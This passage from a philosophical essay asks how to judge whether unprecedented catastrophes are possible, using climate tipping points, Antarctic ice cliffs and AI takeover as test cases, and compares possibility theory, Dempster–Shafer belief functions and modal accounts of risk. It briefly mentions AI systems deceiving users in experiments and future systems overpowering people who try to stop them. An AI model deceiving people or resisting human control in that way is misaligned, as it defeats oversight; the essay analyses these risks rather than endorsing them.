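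A stricter version, which Katzav takes from the philosopher Keith DeRose, also requires that no practicable investigation would show the claim to be false. This doesn't help much, because a claim can meet that requirement when scientists know very little about the subject. In the 1970s and 1980s, no feasible research could have refuted a claim that greenhouse gas emissions would delay the next ice age by some particular number of tens of thousands of years. The models were too simple to reveal much about the length of any delay, so Katzav thinks scientists were close to ignorant about it. An AI takeover also passes the test, since no experiment available today could show that no future system will ever take over.

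Other philosophers require some evidence in favour of a claim. Katzav objects that they don't say how much, and that some of them seem satisfied if the claim merely doesn't contradict the evidence.

Betz's own test is much more demanding, because it requires a claim to be consistent with everything we know. One contradiction is enough to reject a scenario, but accepting one would require checking it against all of that knowledge, which Katzav thinks can't be done in practice. Even the most extensive climate studies use only part of the relevant evidence, because some factors matter in ways that nobody can quantify with the available data, theory and computing power. No one could complete the check for the ice cliffs, and it would be harder still for an AI takeover, which involves politics and economics as well as engineering.

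Katzav proposes a test between these extremes. Under this test, a claim is possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with knowledge that at least approximates "the basic way things are" in the relevant domain, meaning the domain's circumstances and its laws or mechanisms. To show that an event is possible, someone has to show that similar circumstances, working through similar laws or mechanisms, could cause it.

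On Katzav's account, this is how a delay to the next ice age became an established possibility. Simple models had already predicted delays, but climate scientists did not consider that sufficient. They accepted the possibility once it appeared in "Earth system models of intermediate complexity", which are cruder than full climate models but still represent the climate in three dimensions as it changes over time. Katzav also wants possibilities to correspond to real potentialities of the climate system, so he intends his epistemic test to track objective possibility.

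Katzav thinks ice-cliff collapse does not yet pass this test, because the evidence is too thin and conflicting. He cites a 2024 study by Morlighem and colleagues, which found that West Antarctica may not be vulnerable to this kind of collapse this century. He does not conclude that the collapse is impossible. His approach allows for possibilities that deserve research even though it is unclear whether anyone should act on them yet.

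Katzav doesn't discuss AI, but his test seems to give a similar result for an AI takeover. Parts of the scenario may pass, but nobody has established that the whole scenario is possible. Researchers can examine how AI systems learn and whether existing ones deceive their users in experiments. But a takeover would also require more capable systems to defeat the people trying to stop them, and nobody has a model of that contest comparable to a climate model.

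A nuclear bomb would have failed Katzav's test in 1937 because physicists had not yet discovered nuclear fission, and this counts partly against the test. They discovered fission at the end of 1938, and a bomb destroyed Hiroshima less than seven years later. New technologies often depend on mechanisms that nobody understands yet, so a government that prepared only for what passes the test could have very little time to prepare for such technologies.

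Hopster's *Future value change* sets a less specific requirement. Hopster calls a state of affairs a "real possibility" if it could still develop from the state of the world at a given time. Real possibilities can become nearer or more remote as time passes. "Realistic possibilities" are those that people judge, as best they can, to be real. They must be consistent with background knowledge and also have positive support, such as a well-understood and scientifically plausible mechanism or a historical precedent. Hopster, who is writing about how moral values may change, borrows the philosopher John Danaher's example of a future society that recognises only one good, the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Nothing strictly excludes such a society, but it isn't a realistic possibility because it has no positive support.

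Hopster cites the geological record of massive rises in sea level as a reason to take radical long-term climate change seriously. That record supports a large contribution from Antarctica eventually, but does not show that ice cliffs can collapse fast enough to matter by 2100. We might therefore know that a catastrophic rise is possible by 2500 and still be unsure whether it is possible by 2100. An AI takeover as a whole has no precedent, so the case that one is possible depends on a mechanism like the one in the paperclip scenario. People who think a takeover is realistic consider this mechanism well supported, while many critics do not.

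The table gives the results. Katzav himself made the judgement on the ice cliffs under his test. The other judgements apply the tests to cases that their proponents do not discuss.

| Test of possibility | Ice cliffs add substantially to sea level by 2100 | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognises that knowledge excludes it | Passes | Passes |
| It is consistent with everything we know (Betz) | Nobody can complete the check | Nobody can complete the check |
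| Something like the actual circumstances and mechanisms could produce it (Katzav) | Not yet established | Not established as a whole |
| A mechanism or precedent supports it (Hopster) | Precedent for the size of the rise but not for its speed | Depends on a disputed mechanism |

Katzav's test is the most useful for expensive decisions, because it requires evidence that people could realistically obtain. Hopster's looser requirement seems better for deciding what to study. Katzav admits he has not shown that the possibilities that pass his test match the real potentialities of the climate. He thinks this would only require showing that there is no real possibility that his approach is unreliable. That argument is nearly circular, because it relies on the kind of judgement whose reliability is in question.

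### Evidence from precedents and models

The best evidence that something is possible is that it has happened. If it hasn't, the fact that something similar has happened can also be evidence. *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models* (Sjölin Wirling, 2022) starts from the philosopher Sónia Roca-Royes's account of this kind of reasoning. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether Joey, a young horse, could jump a fence 1.3 metres high. Clover and Milton, two horses of the same breed and size, have jumped such fences, so the buyer can reasonably conclude that Joey could too. Roca-Royes calls Clover and Milton "epistemic counterparts" of Joey, meaning that what has happened to them is evidence of what is possible for Joey.

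This reasoning partly answers critics who ask why anyone should trust judgements of possibility but not estimates of probability. A few successful jumps by similar horses are enough to show that Joey could clear the fence. The buyer would need a record of many attempts, including the failures, to estimate how often Joey would clear it.

The counterparts have to be similar in the respects that matter. Clover, a mare, has given birth to a foal, but this doesn't show that Joey, a stallion, could do so. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 is a good guide to how far a similar eruption would cool the planet today, but a poor guide to its effect on the food trade, which has changed enormously since. Military coups show that a small group can seize a state, but the plotters are people and depend on soldiers who obey them, so it is far from clear that coups are similar enough to an AI takeover to be evidence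 that one is possible.

If the buyer asks about a fence of 2.55 metres, and no similar horse has ever jumped one, the method gives no answer. Researchers who study unprecedented catastrophes often have this problem. Sjölin Wirling suggests that scientists who lack a counterpart can build a model to serve as one. To find out whether a new virus could spread through a population in a certain way, they would model the population and see whether the virus spreads that way in the model. If the model resembles the real population in the relevant respects, they can justifiably conclude that the real virus could spread like that too.

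Modellers need prior knowledge to judge which features of the world are relevant. Epidemiologists know from other diseases that contacts between people and the length of the infectious period matter, so they have good reason to include both in a model of a new virus. Modellers of an AI takeover have less experience to draw on when they decide what to include. A model can therefore extend what people have learned from precedents, but it is weaker evidence where there are few relevant precedents.

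Models also contain assumptions that their makers know to be false. In their introduction, Knuuttila and colleagues report an argument by Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff that false assumptions may do less damage in a model that explores an objective possibility that never came about than in one that describes an actual system. This seems right for many purposes, but the conditions in the model still matter. If the Atlantic circulation in a climate model collapses under ten times the realistic amount of fresh water, the result shows that a collapse is possible if that much water enters the ocean. To conclude that a collapse could really happen, scientists need to show either that so much water could arrive or that less would be enough.

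Dethier argues in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* that people should start by assuming that models provide evidence about probabilities and the actual world in at least some cases. A model good enough to show what could happen may well be informative about how likely it is. A model needs roughly the right mechanism to show that something can happen, but scientists must also know how the model's errors affect its results to show how likely it is. They sometimes know this, and reporting only a possibility would then leave out useful information.

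Explaining how a catastrophe could occur also supports the claim that it is possible. Philosophers often treat a "how-possibly" explanation as a preliminary step that researchers later develop into an account of what actually happened. For a future catastrophe, nobody can complete that account until it is too late, so the explanation has to be useful as it stands. It can break the event into steps, so that people can look for precedents or build models for each one. But steps that are each possible may not be possible together. Someone could be in London or in Sydney at noon tomorrow, but not both. An account of an AI takeover might likewise need systems unreliable enough to ignore their instructions and reliable enough that people put them in charge of everything. Its author would have to explain how the same systems could be both.

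Norton's general rule, which covers all these kinds of support, is that something is empirically possible relative to a body of evidence if that evidence gives it some inductive support. The support doesn't have to come from a precedent. For example, physicists knew from theories of gravity and stars that a sufficiently massive star could collapse into a black hole, and those theories rest on evidence about other things. The support comes in degrees, but it doesn't have to be a probability.

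Norton also allows for a minimum level of support, below which a claim doesn't count as possible. In his example, a fair coin is tossed ten times and the threshold is 0.001. The probability of getting no heads is 1 in 1,024, just under the threshold, so ten tails in a row doesn't count as possible. Such a threshold would be dangerous in the study of catastrophes, because a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, with a probability of about 1 in 14,000, would also count as impossible. Norton describes the threshold as optional and its level as arbitrary, so catastrophe researchers can lower it or do without one. But then very weak evidence will be enough for a disaster to count as possible, which brings back a milder version of Betz's endless list.

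### From a list of possibilities to understanding

A government could have good evidence that fifty catastrophes are possible and still not know what to do about any of them. It would lack what Le Bihan, in *Enlightening falsehoods*, calls modal understanding, which she defines as knowing how to "navigate" some of a phenomenon's possibility space. This space consists of the dependency structures that could produce the phenomenon and the relations between those structures. A dependency structure is a set of factors and how they depend on one another.

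Le Bihan distinguishes three levels of this skill and illustrates them with gases. At the first level, a student understands how the ideal gas model, which treats molecules as points with no forces between them, produces the behaviour of thin gases. At the second, the student also understands how this model relates to the van der Waals model, which gives molecules a size and an attraction to one another and so can explain how a gas turns into a liquid. At the third, the student knows constraints that apply to every possible model. For example, the ideal gas law can't hold at very low temperatures, because it would contradict the third law of thermodynamics.

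Her account concerns phenomena scientists have already observed, but it extends fairly naturally to a global famine that hasn't happened. At the first level, a planner knows how an eruption could cause hunger even in a country with a normal harvest, by reducing harvests in other countries, which then stop exporting. At the second, the planner can compare this with a solar storm, after which there may be plenty of grain but no fuel to move it. Buying more grain abroad would help after the eruption, if anyone would sell it, but would do little after the storm. At the third level, the planner knows that in any famine, people starve only if the food that reaches them stays below what they need for longer than their stocks last.

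Le Bihan says that people show modal understanding by answering questions about what would happen if things were different, defending their answers against criticism, and applying what they know to new cases. These abilities help to distinguish modal understanding from vivid imagination. A novelist might describe the famine in far more detail than the planner but be unable to say how it would change if the eruption came a month after the harvest.

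A fluent planner could also answer every question wrongly, so Collin Rice, in his chapter of *Modeling the Possible*, requires the answers to be at least approximately correct. In his view, someone understands a phenomenon if they grasp what would happen in some possible situations and so can correctly answer a range of "what if" questions. Each further possibility, connection or correct answer deepens their understanding, however remote the possibility. He calls this the "all-possibilities-count" view.

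Rice defends it by showing that proposed restrictions leave out too much. One would count only situations close to the actual world, which would exclude the Hardy–Weinberg model, from which biologists learn a great deal. The model describes an infinitely large population that mates at random, with no selection, migration or mutation. If two variants of a gene make up proportions *p* and *q* of the total, the three possible combinations settle at *p*², 2*pq* and *q*² and stay there in later generations. No real population is like this, but the model shows the effect of heredity alone, and the result could not be derived without the false assumptions.

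Rice also rejects the view that only situations people could bring about should count, since cosmologists learn from models in which the fundamental constants of the universe have different values. Nor does he think the questions must interest scientists. Someone in the nineteenth century who could correctly answer questions about climate change would have understood something about it, even if no scientist was interested. Rice had already argued in *Understanding Realism* (2021) that inaccurate models can provide understanding because they give people true information about what is possible.

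Rice's view need not conflict with Katzav's warning that people can't reason well with too many possibilities, because Katzav is concerned with which possibilities people should act on and Rice with which ones they can learn from. For example, a government could learn which medicines its country can't make by studying what would happen if all international trade stopped overnight, without expecting that to happen or preparing for it.

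People run into problems when they lose track of which possibilities are realistic. Rice considers young-earth creationists, who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon. Geologists can learn something by asking how a flood could have carved it, because they find that the world would have had to be very different. Creationists mistakenly think a flood could have done it under the actual conditions, so they get many other questions about the canyon wrong. Rice suggests that people may need some sense of whether a possibility is, or could be, actual before it adds to their understanding. Planners need a similar sense of which scenarios could develop from the present state of the world, which Hopster calls real possibilities.

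A new scenario probably helps more when it differs widely from those already considered. Rice compares someone who knows how the temperature of a gas responds to pressures of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 atmospheres with someone who knows how it responds to 0.1, 0.5, 8 and 10. Both know four possibilities, but the second person probably understands the relationship better. Similarly, a planner with four scenarios for eruptions of slightly different sizes would probably learn more by replacing three of them with a pandemic, a solar storm and a war.

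### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

People can test whether a scenario is possible only after somebody has described it. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb overlooked a lithium reaction that was objectively possible, so nobody tested whether it could happen.

Norton's account covers such cases in principle, because he treats support as a relation between evidence and claims that holds whether or not anyone notices it. If the evidence available in 1954 already gave some support to the lithium reaction, then the larger yield was empirically possible on that evidence, even though nobody had listed it as a possibility. But the account gives bomb designers no way to discover possibilities they have missed.

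Hopster shows how easily a list can omit something important. Danaher had suggested mapping possible future moralities partly from the goods that philosophers recognise, such as pleasure, friendship and knowledge. Hopster objects that people add new values and reinterpret old ones. Sustainability became a clearly stated and widely held value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and privacy, once a physical notion, came to concern information. Someone mapping the future of morality in 1900 from a list of recognised goods would probably have left out sustainability. Hopster recommends asking what problems societies are likely to face, since new values often develop in response to them. A researcher could look for catastrophes in a similar way, by asking what pressures a food or power system will be under in thirty years instead of going through a list of known hazards. This may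 uncover unfamiliar scenarios, but no one can tell how many remain. Rice thinks that some possibilities may be beyond human understanding.

Le Bihan's third level gives a better reason for hope, because a general constraint also applies to possibilities that nobody has described. Her example is Bell's theorem in quantum physics, which shows that no theory, even one not yet written, can account for all quantum phenomena if it both gives each experiment a single outcome and rules out influences between distant places. The constraint on famines is similar. Whatever causes a famine, the food reaching people must fall short for longer than their stocks last, so a reserve near where they live could help even if nobody foresaw the cause.

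However, people can be wrong about what is impossible, often because of an assumption they haven't noticed. Norton's example is the round square, which philosophers like to cite as something that could not exist. On a sphere, the equator is a circle. It can also be divided into four equal lines, each as straight as a line on a sphere can be, and it looks the same after a quarter turn, so by one reasonable definition it is also a square. Those who called a round square impossible were assuming that space is flat. The argument for a food reserve also rests on an assumption that is easy to miss, that the food will still be safe to eat. A disaster that nobody has imagined might contaminate the stores along with the fields.

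## Can possibilities be ranked without probabilities?

A government with good evidence that fifty catastrophes are possible still has to decide which ones matter most. People usually rank dangers by probability, but mathematicians and philosophers have developed several other measures. Some need only an order, from more to less possible, and produce coarse rankings with many ties. Others produce finer rankings but need numbers that may be as hard to justify as the probabilities they replace.

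### Possibility theory

In possibility theory, each outcome x has a degree of possibility π(x) between 0 and 1. An outcome with π = 0 is impossible, one with π = 1 is fully possible, and anything between is partly possible. At least one outcome must have the value 1. If none does, the list of outcomes may be incomplete. Two measures extend this to a set of outcomes A:

Π(A) = sup π(x), taken over the outcomes in A

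N(A) = inf (1 − π(x)), taken over the outcomes outside A.

For a finite list, "sup" and "inf" simply mean the largest and the smallest value. Π(A), the possibility of A, is therefore the possibility of its most possible member. N(A), the necessity of A, is high only if everything outside A is close to impossible. The rule for joining two sets is

Π(A ∪ B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)).

Suppose planners assign a possibility (π) of 1 to a sea-level rise below 1 metre by 2100, 1 to a rise of 1 to 2 metres, and 0.4 to a rise above 2 metres. The possibility of a rise above 1 metre is max(1, 0.4) = 1, but its necessity is 0, because a smaller rise is also fully possible. The necessity of a rise below 2 metres is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

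Two outcomes that exclude each other can both have a possibility of 1, but they cannot both have a probability of 1. If the planners divide "above 2 metres" into two ranges and give each a possibility of 0.4, the possibility of "above 2 metres" is still 0.4, whereas two probabilities of 0.4 would add up to 0.8. Not having to add the values is useful when nobody knows the right way to divide up the outcomes. Katzav points out that when climate scientists start from equal probabilities, their results for climate sensitivity depend on whether they list values of sensitivity alone or sensitivity and feedbacks together.

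Katzav defends possibilism, the view that people should express some uncertainty as possibilities instead of probabilities. He interprets the scale by how people should respond to each possibility. People should take full possibilities seriously in practice. Partial possibilities range from those that deserve no attention, to those that deserve only research, to those where it is unclear whether anyone should act. On this reading, a super-eruption before 2100 is fully possible, though rare, while the collapse of Antarctica's ice cliffs by then is only partly possible.

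The planners don't have to defend the exact value 0.4 as they would a probability, because the rule for joining sets needs only an order. They could replace 1, 0.4 and 0 with "possible", "doubtful" and "impossible" and lose very little. They could no longer claim that one outcome is 2.5 times as possible as another, but they had no grounds for that claim.

The greater weakness is that the theory doesn't rank full possibilities against one another. If all fifty of the government's catastrophes are fully possible, they all share the top rank. Katzav acknowledges this, and notes that in everyday reasoning people do treat some full possibilities as more remote than others.

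### What agreement between models adds

Suppose ten climate models all simulate a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, and each is good enough to establish that the collapse is fully possible. The first model brings the degree of possibility to 1, and the other nine cannot raise it. Katzav considers this a merit, since the models may all share a mistake. For the same reason, a result does not become more possible when it survives changes to a model's parameters.

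Ignoring agreement among independent pieces of evidence would be a mistake. Three studies might each report a result that is four times as likely if a collapse is coming as if it isn't. Someone who began at even odds of a collapse should move to 64 to 1, or about 98%, if the studies are independent, but only to 4 to 1, or 80%, if they are really one study in three versions.

Possibility theory can represent this difference after all, through its rule for updating a hypothesis h on evidence e:

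Π(h | e) = min(1, Π(e | h) / Π(e | not h)).

The rule uses no prior, which Katzav counts as another advantage. Suppose that agreement among the three studies is fully possible if a collapse is coming, but has a possibility of only 0.1 if it isn't. By the rule, the possibility of a collapse is then 1 and the possibility of no collapse falls to 0.1, so the necessity of a collapse rises to 0.9. If a shared flaw could easily have made all three studies agree, their agreement is fully possible either way, and the necessity stays at 0.

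Agreement among the models therefore counts as evidence when it makes the alternative less possible. Someone still has to judge whether the models could all be wrong together, which is about as hard as it is when assigning probabilities.

### Possibilities as limits on probability

Some researchers treat possibility theory as a way to work with probabilities that nobody can specify exactly. They start from a range of acceptable probability distributions and read Π(A) as the highest probability any of them assigns to A, and N(A) as the lowest. On this reading, the planners' figures mean that a rise above 2 metres has a probability of at most 40%, and a rise below 2 metres a probability of at least 60%.

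Le Cozannet and colleagues took this approach to sea level in 2017. The IPCC's fifth assessment had given a probability of at least 66% to a rise between 0.52 and 0.98 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. Le Cozannet and colleagues assigned a possibility of 1 to that range and at most 0.34 to anything outside it. Scientists disagreed about the greatest rise that could occur, so the team drew up three versions, with maximums of 1.5, 2 and 5 metres, and averaged them with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Only the third version allows a rise of 3 metres, so the averaged possibility of that rise is at most 0.1 × 0.34, or 0.034.

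Katzav objects that this brings back the IPCC's 66%, one of the figures that possibilists distrust. He also argues that an event with a probability of up to 34% cannot be a merely partial possibility, since nobody should ignore it in practice. And a low upper limit on an event's probability doesn't show whether scientists know that the event is rare or haven't yet established that it can happen.

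The last objection is the most serious, although a defender could answer it by reporting both a lower and an upper probability. A probability between 0.9% and 1.1% suggests a rare event that scientists understand, while one between 0% and 30% suggests ignorance. Katzav doubts that anyone can give an informative upper limit for something like the ice cliffs, where the evidence is likely to change a great deal. If he is right, the range in such cases runs from 0% to 100% and can't be used to rank possibilities. Where scientists have grounds for a limit, an upper probability gives an engineer more information than "partly possible".

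### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses a different theory, Dempster–Shafer theory, to reason about catastrophes from AI. ("P(doom)" is the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) The theory separates the evidence for a claim from the evidence against it and allows for ignorance.

Lohn asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Since two sides are blank, at most four can have stars, which makes the plausibility 4/6. The difference of 3/6 reflects ignorance about the hidden sides. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a star a probability of 1/3.

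In general, an analyst distributes a total weight of 1 over sets of outcomes. Weight on a set means only that the outcome lies somewhere in it. The belief in a set A is the total weight on sets that lie wholly within A, and the plausibility of A is the total weight on sets that overlap it. The planners' sea-level figures fit this scheme if they put a weight of 0.6 on "below 2 metres" and 0.4 on the whole range. The plausibilities of the three outcomes are then 1, 1 and 0.4, the same as their degrees of possibility. The belief in a rise below 2 metres is 0.6, but the belief is 0 for both a rise below 1 metre and a rise of 1 to 2 metres, because evidence can support a range without supporting any particular part of it.

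For a yes-or-no question, Lohn writes the weights as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty of catastrophe, N is certainty of no catastrophe and I is ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is C, and the plausibility of catastrophe is C + I. The triplet for a star on the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

These two measures can rank dangers in opposite orders. Suppose a well-studied hazard has the triplet [0.2, 0.7, 0.1] and a new technology has [0.05, 0.05, 0.9]. The hazard ranks first by belief (0.2 versus 0.05), but the technology ranks first by plausibility (0.95 versus 0.3). Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly high plausibilities and so prompt more aggressive policies. But any claim that nobody has investigated has a plausibility of 1, so a government that ranked dangers by plausibility would get something like Betz's endless list of unrefuted disasters.

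Lohn's practical advice is more modest and easier to accept. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. An expert might say 5% because there is strong evidence against a catastrophe or because there is no evidence either way, and policymakers can't tell which from the probability alone.

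### Combining two experts

Two rules for combining evidence differ in how they deal with conflict. In an example Lohn borrows from courtroom reasoning, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, and a witness who is 75% reliable accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one murderer, the witnesses can't both be right. The weight for Mustard is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, the weight for Plum is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and the chance that neither witness is reliable is 0.05. The remaining 0.6 is the weight for both witnesses being reliable, which counts as conflict because their accusations contradict each other.

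Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up everything else, here by dividing by 0.4. Mustard gets 0.5, Plum 0.375, and ignorance 0.125. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance, which leaves Mustard with 0.2, Plum with 0.15, and ignorance with 0.65.

Suppose one expert is 15% confident of an AI catastrophe and another is 20% confident. Before combining their views, an analyst has to decide whether the other 85% and 80% represent ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe. The analyst may also discount both experts as only 30% reliable.

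| What the rest means | Triplets to combine | Rule | Result | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8] | Either | [0.32, 0, 0.68] | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0] | Dempster | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | The same | Yager | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, with 30% reliability | [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] | Dempster | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] | 0.078 | 0.581 |
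| Evidence against, with 30% reliability | The same | Yager | [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] | 0.076 | 0.592 |

In the second case, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29, so Dempster's rule divides these two weights by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71.

The same two opening statements can thus lead to a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Most of that difference comes from what the remainder means, which experts seldom explain when they give a probability.

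Dempster's rule can combine two experts' probabilities of a catastrophe, 15% and 20%, into 4%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if both experts began at 50% and then found independent evidence against a catastrophe. But if both had begun at 1%, their figures would reflect evidence for a catastrophe, and combining them would give about 81%. An analyst who counts the remaining 85% and 80% as "evidence against" without asking where the experts started could therefore be badly wrong.

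Both rules also assume independent evidence, which is rare among experts on AI catastrophe. For two people who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each pair of weights and rescales the results. For the discounted experts in the table, this gives a belief of 0.052, between their separate figures of 0.045 and 0.06.

Lohn concedes that having several rules with different and sometimes paradoxical results is an important shortcoming. The best-known paradox comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In a version about catastrophes, one expert is 99% sure that the next one will be a pandemic, another is 99% sure that it will be a nuclear war, and both give the remaining 1% to an eruption. Combining their judgments with Dempster's rule gives the eruption 100%, because it is the only possibility that neither expert rules out.

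Yager's rule gives a sensible result in this case, almost complete ignorance, but its results can depend on the order in which opinions are combined. Suppose two experts are certain of a catastrophe and a third is certain there will be none. If an analyst combines the two who agree and then adds the third, the result is complete ignorance. If the analyst starts with two who disagree, the result is ignorance at first, but adding the remaining expert makes catastrophe certain. Combining all three at once avoids the problem.

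### Turning belief back into probability

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula p = C/(C + N). This could reconcile the "skeptics" and "concerned" participants, whose estimates of existential catastrophe from AI differed by a factor of 250. The skeptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], which gives 0.001, and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which gives 0.25. Both groups would then find the evidence for catastrophe equally weak and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

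The formula divides the ignorance in the same proportions as the evidence. For the die this gives 1/3, which is reasonable if the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. But for [0.25, 0, 0.75] it gives 0.25/0.25, or certainty. An expert with slight evidence for a catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance would have to call the catastrophe inevitable. With complete ignorance, the formula divides zero by zero.

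A footnote in the report describes ignorance as effectively a uniform prior of 0.5, which suggests splitting it evenly between the two outcomes. The triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75] then gives 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625, a much more sensible answer. But an even split no longer reconciles the two groups' estimates. The skeptics' triplet now gives about 25% and the concerned group's about 50%, so the gap is twofold instead of 250-fold. To arrive at 0.1%, a skeptic could assign at most 0.2% to ignorance. The groups may still agree about the evidence for catastrophe, but an analyst could not tell this from their probabilities and would have to ask them for the triplets directly.

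The objection that the numbers are invented is harder to answer here than in possibility theory, because the rules multiply the weights, so ranking them is not enough. Lohn accepts that both probabilities and beliefs are "attempts to quantify the unknowable". People may find it easier to judge a witness's reliability than the truth of the testimony, but analysts have had much more practice with probabilities. The triplets are most useful for showing how much of an estimate comes from ignorance, even when the figures are rough.

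### Closeness and normality

Philosophers have also tried to rank dangers by how easily they could happen. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and it is close if it differs little from the actual world. Pritchard (2015), in *Risk*, argues that measuring risk by probability misses one kind of risk. On his "modal account", the risk of an event depends on the closeness of the nearest possible world where it happens.

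Pritchard's main example involves two hidden bombs. One will explode if six particular numbers come up in a lottery. The other will explode only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, a weak football team beats Manchester United by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. The odds against each explosion are 14 million to one. Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is clearly riskier, because only a few balls would have to fall differently for it to explode.

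Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) put these cases to 105 people in *Varieties of Risk*. Most preferred to face the second bomb rather than the lottery bomb, but most also judged the risks equal, and only about a third thought the lottery bomb riskier. Some people may have disbelieved the stated odds. A bookmaker offered the researchers 5,000 to 1 on a similar football result, and three independent events that unlikely would have a joint probability of about 1 in 125 billion.

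Closeness matters to planners. At the Van Norman dam, for example, little would have had to change for the near miss to become a disaster. But there is no agreed way to measure the closeness of an event that has had no near misses. People who think an AI takeover requires only more powerful versions of existing systems would rank it as closer than people who think it requires a mechanism nobody has discovered, and their rankings would only reflect that disagreement.

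A more basic problem with the modal account is that it implies whatever actually happens was at maximal risk of happening, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. Ebert and colleagues imagine someone about to drill into the wall of an Australian house built in the 1970s. If the wall contains asbestos, the risk that it does is maximal, so she can't judge the risk to be low without assuming that the wall contains no asbestos.

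Pritchard replies by distinguishing the actual risk from a reasonable assessment of it. Martin Smith argues in *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) that the objection still stands. O’Sullivan and Mace explain in *Reverse-Engineering Risk* (2024) why it matters in practice. A woman deciding whether to run a marathon is at high risk if she has a hidden heart condition and at low risk if she doesn't, but she has no idea whether she has one. People preparing for an unprecedented catastrophe are usually in the same position.

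Ebert and colleagues therefore propose a "normic" account, which ranks worlds by how normal they are given the evidence. An event is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation, as when a reliable car fails to start. The lottery bomb's explosion would not need such an explanation, but the other bomb's would. On this account, two neighbours with the same evidence about their walls also face the same risk, whatever the walls contain. O'Sullivan and Mace consider this the core of the everyday concept of risk, since the runner can apply it without statistics or calculations.

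Normality is a poor guide to catastrophes without precedent, however. The Castle Bravo bomb's unexpectedly large yield had a low normic risk, because it would have called for a special explanation given the evidence its designers had. Human extinction by almost any route would also call for such an explanation, so a normic ranking would place most of the dangers in this field near the bottom.

### When small risks add up

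Someone will be late for a meeting only if her car breaks down or she meets a traffic jam. Both risks are low, so she concludes that the risk of being late is low. Ebert and colleagues call this "checklist reasoning" and note that regulators depend on something like it when they disregard every risk below a threshold. The reasoning is valid if risk means closeness or abnormality, because the risk of "P or Q" then equals the higher of the two risks, as in possibility theory. It fails if risk means probability, since the chance of rolling a five or a six is 1/3 although the chance of each is 1/6.

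Ebert and colleagues count it as an advantage of these accounts that they make checklist reasoning valid, though they allow that the practices may need reform. In the study of catastrophes, this looks more like a defect. If there are 100 independent routes to a disaster and each has a probability of 0.1%, the chance that at least one occurs is about 9.5%. Under the rule for closeness or possibility, the disaster as a whole ranks no higher than its highest-ranked route, so a government could dismiss all 100 routes one at a time and overlook their combined risk.

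Closeness and normality are also insensitive to large differences in odds. Ebert and colleagues describe a third bomb, which explodes if six numbers come up in a lottery with odds of about a billion to one. Its explosion is as close and as normal as the first bomb's, though about seventy times less likely. They conclude that probability and normality are two legitimate kinds of risk and that neither can replace the other. Smith uses normality more narrowly in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, to determine which possibilities a person may ignore before weighing the rest.

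Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, try to combine closeness with the proportion of worlds in which an event happens. Each world i has a similarity sᵢ to the actual world, greater than 0 and at most 1. The risk of p is

R(p) = (sum of sᵢ over the worlds where p is true) / (sum of sᵢ over all worlds).

In one example, five worlds have similarities to the actual world of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 3. An event that happens only in the two worlds at 0.7 has a risk of 1.4/3, or about 0.47. An event that happens only in the two most distant worlds has a risk of 0.6/3, or 0.2, even though both events happen in two worlds out of five. Small risks now add up, and the theory can be used to calculate how much greater one risk is than another.

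But these scores obey all the rules of probability. Hirvelä and Paterson answer that their theory also requires closer worlds to receive higher values, and so offers a principled way to choose priors. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, replies that the theory is so similar to the probabilistic account that it may share its faults. He imagines a huge pile of revolvers with a single bullet among them. Someone takes a revolver at random, aims it at an innocent person and pulls the trigger. Smith thinks the victim faces a high risk however many revolvers there are. But the unified score, like the probability, shrinks towards zero as the pile grows, provided the bullet could be in any chamber and the worlds for each possible position are about equally close.

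People can disagree about the revolvers, but the theory has a more practical drawback for ranking catastrophes. It requires a similarity value for every possible world. Nobody can supply these values for a future with advanced AI, so asking an expert for a probability would be simpler.

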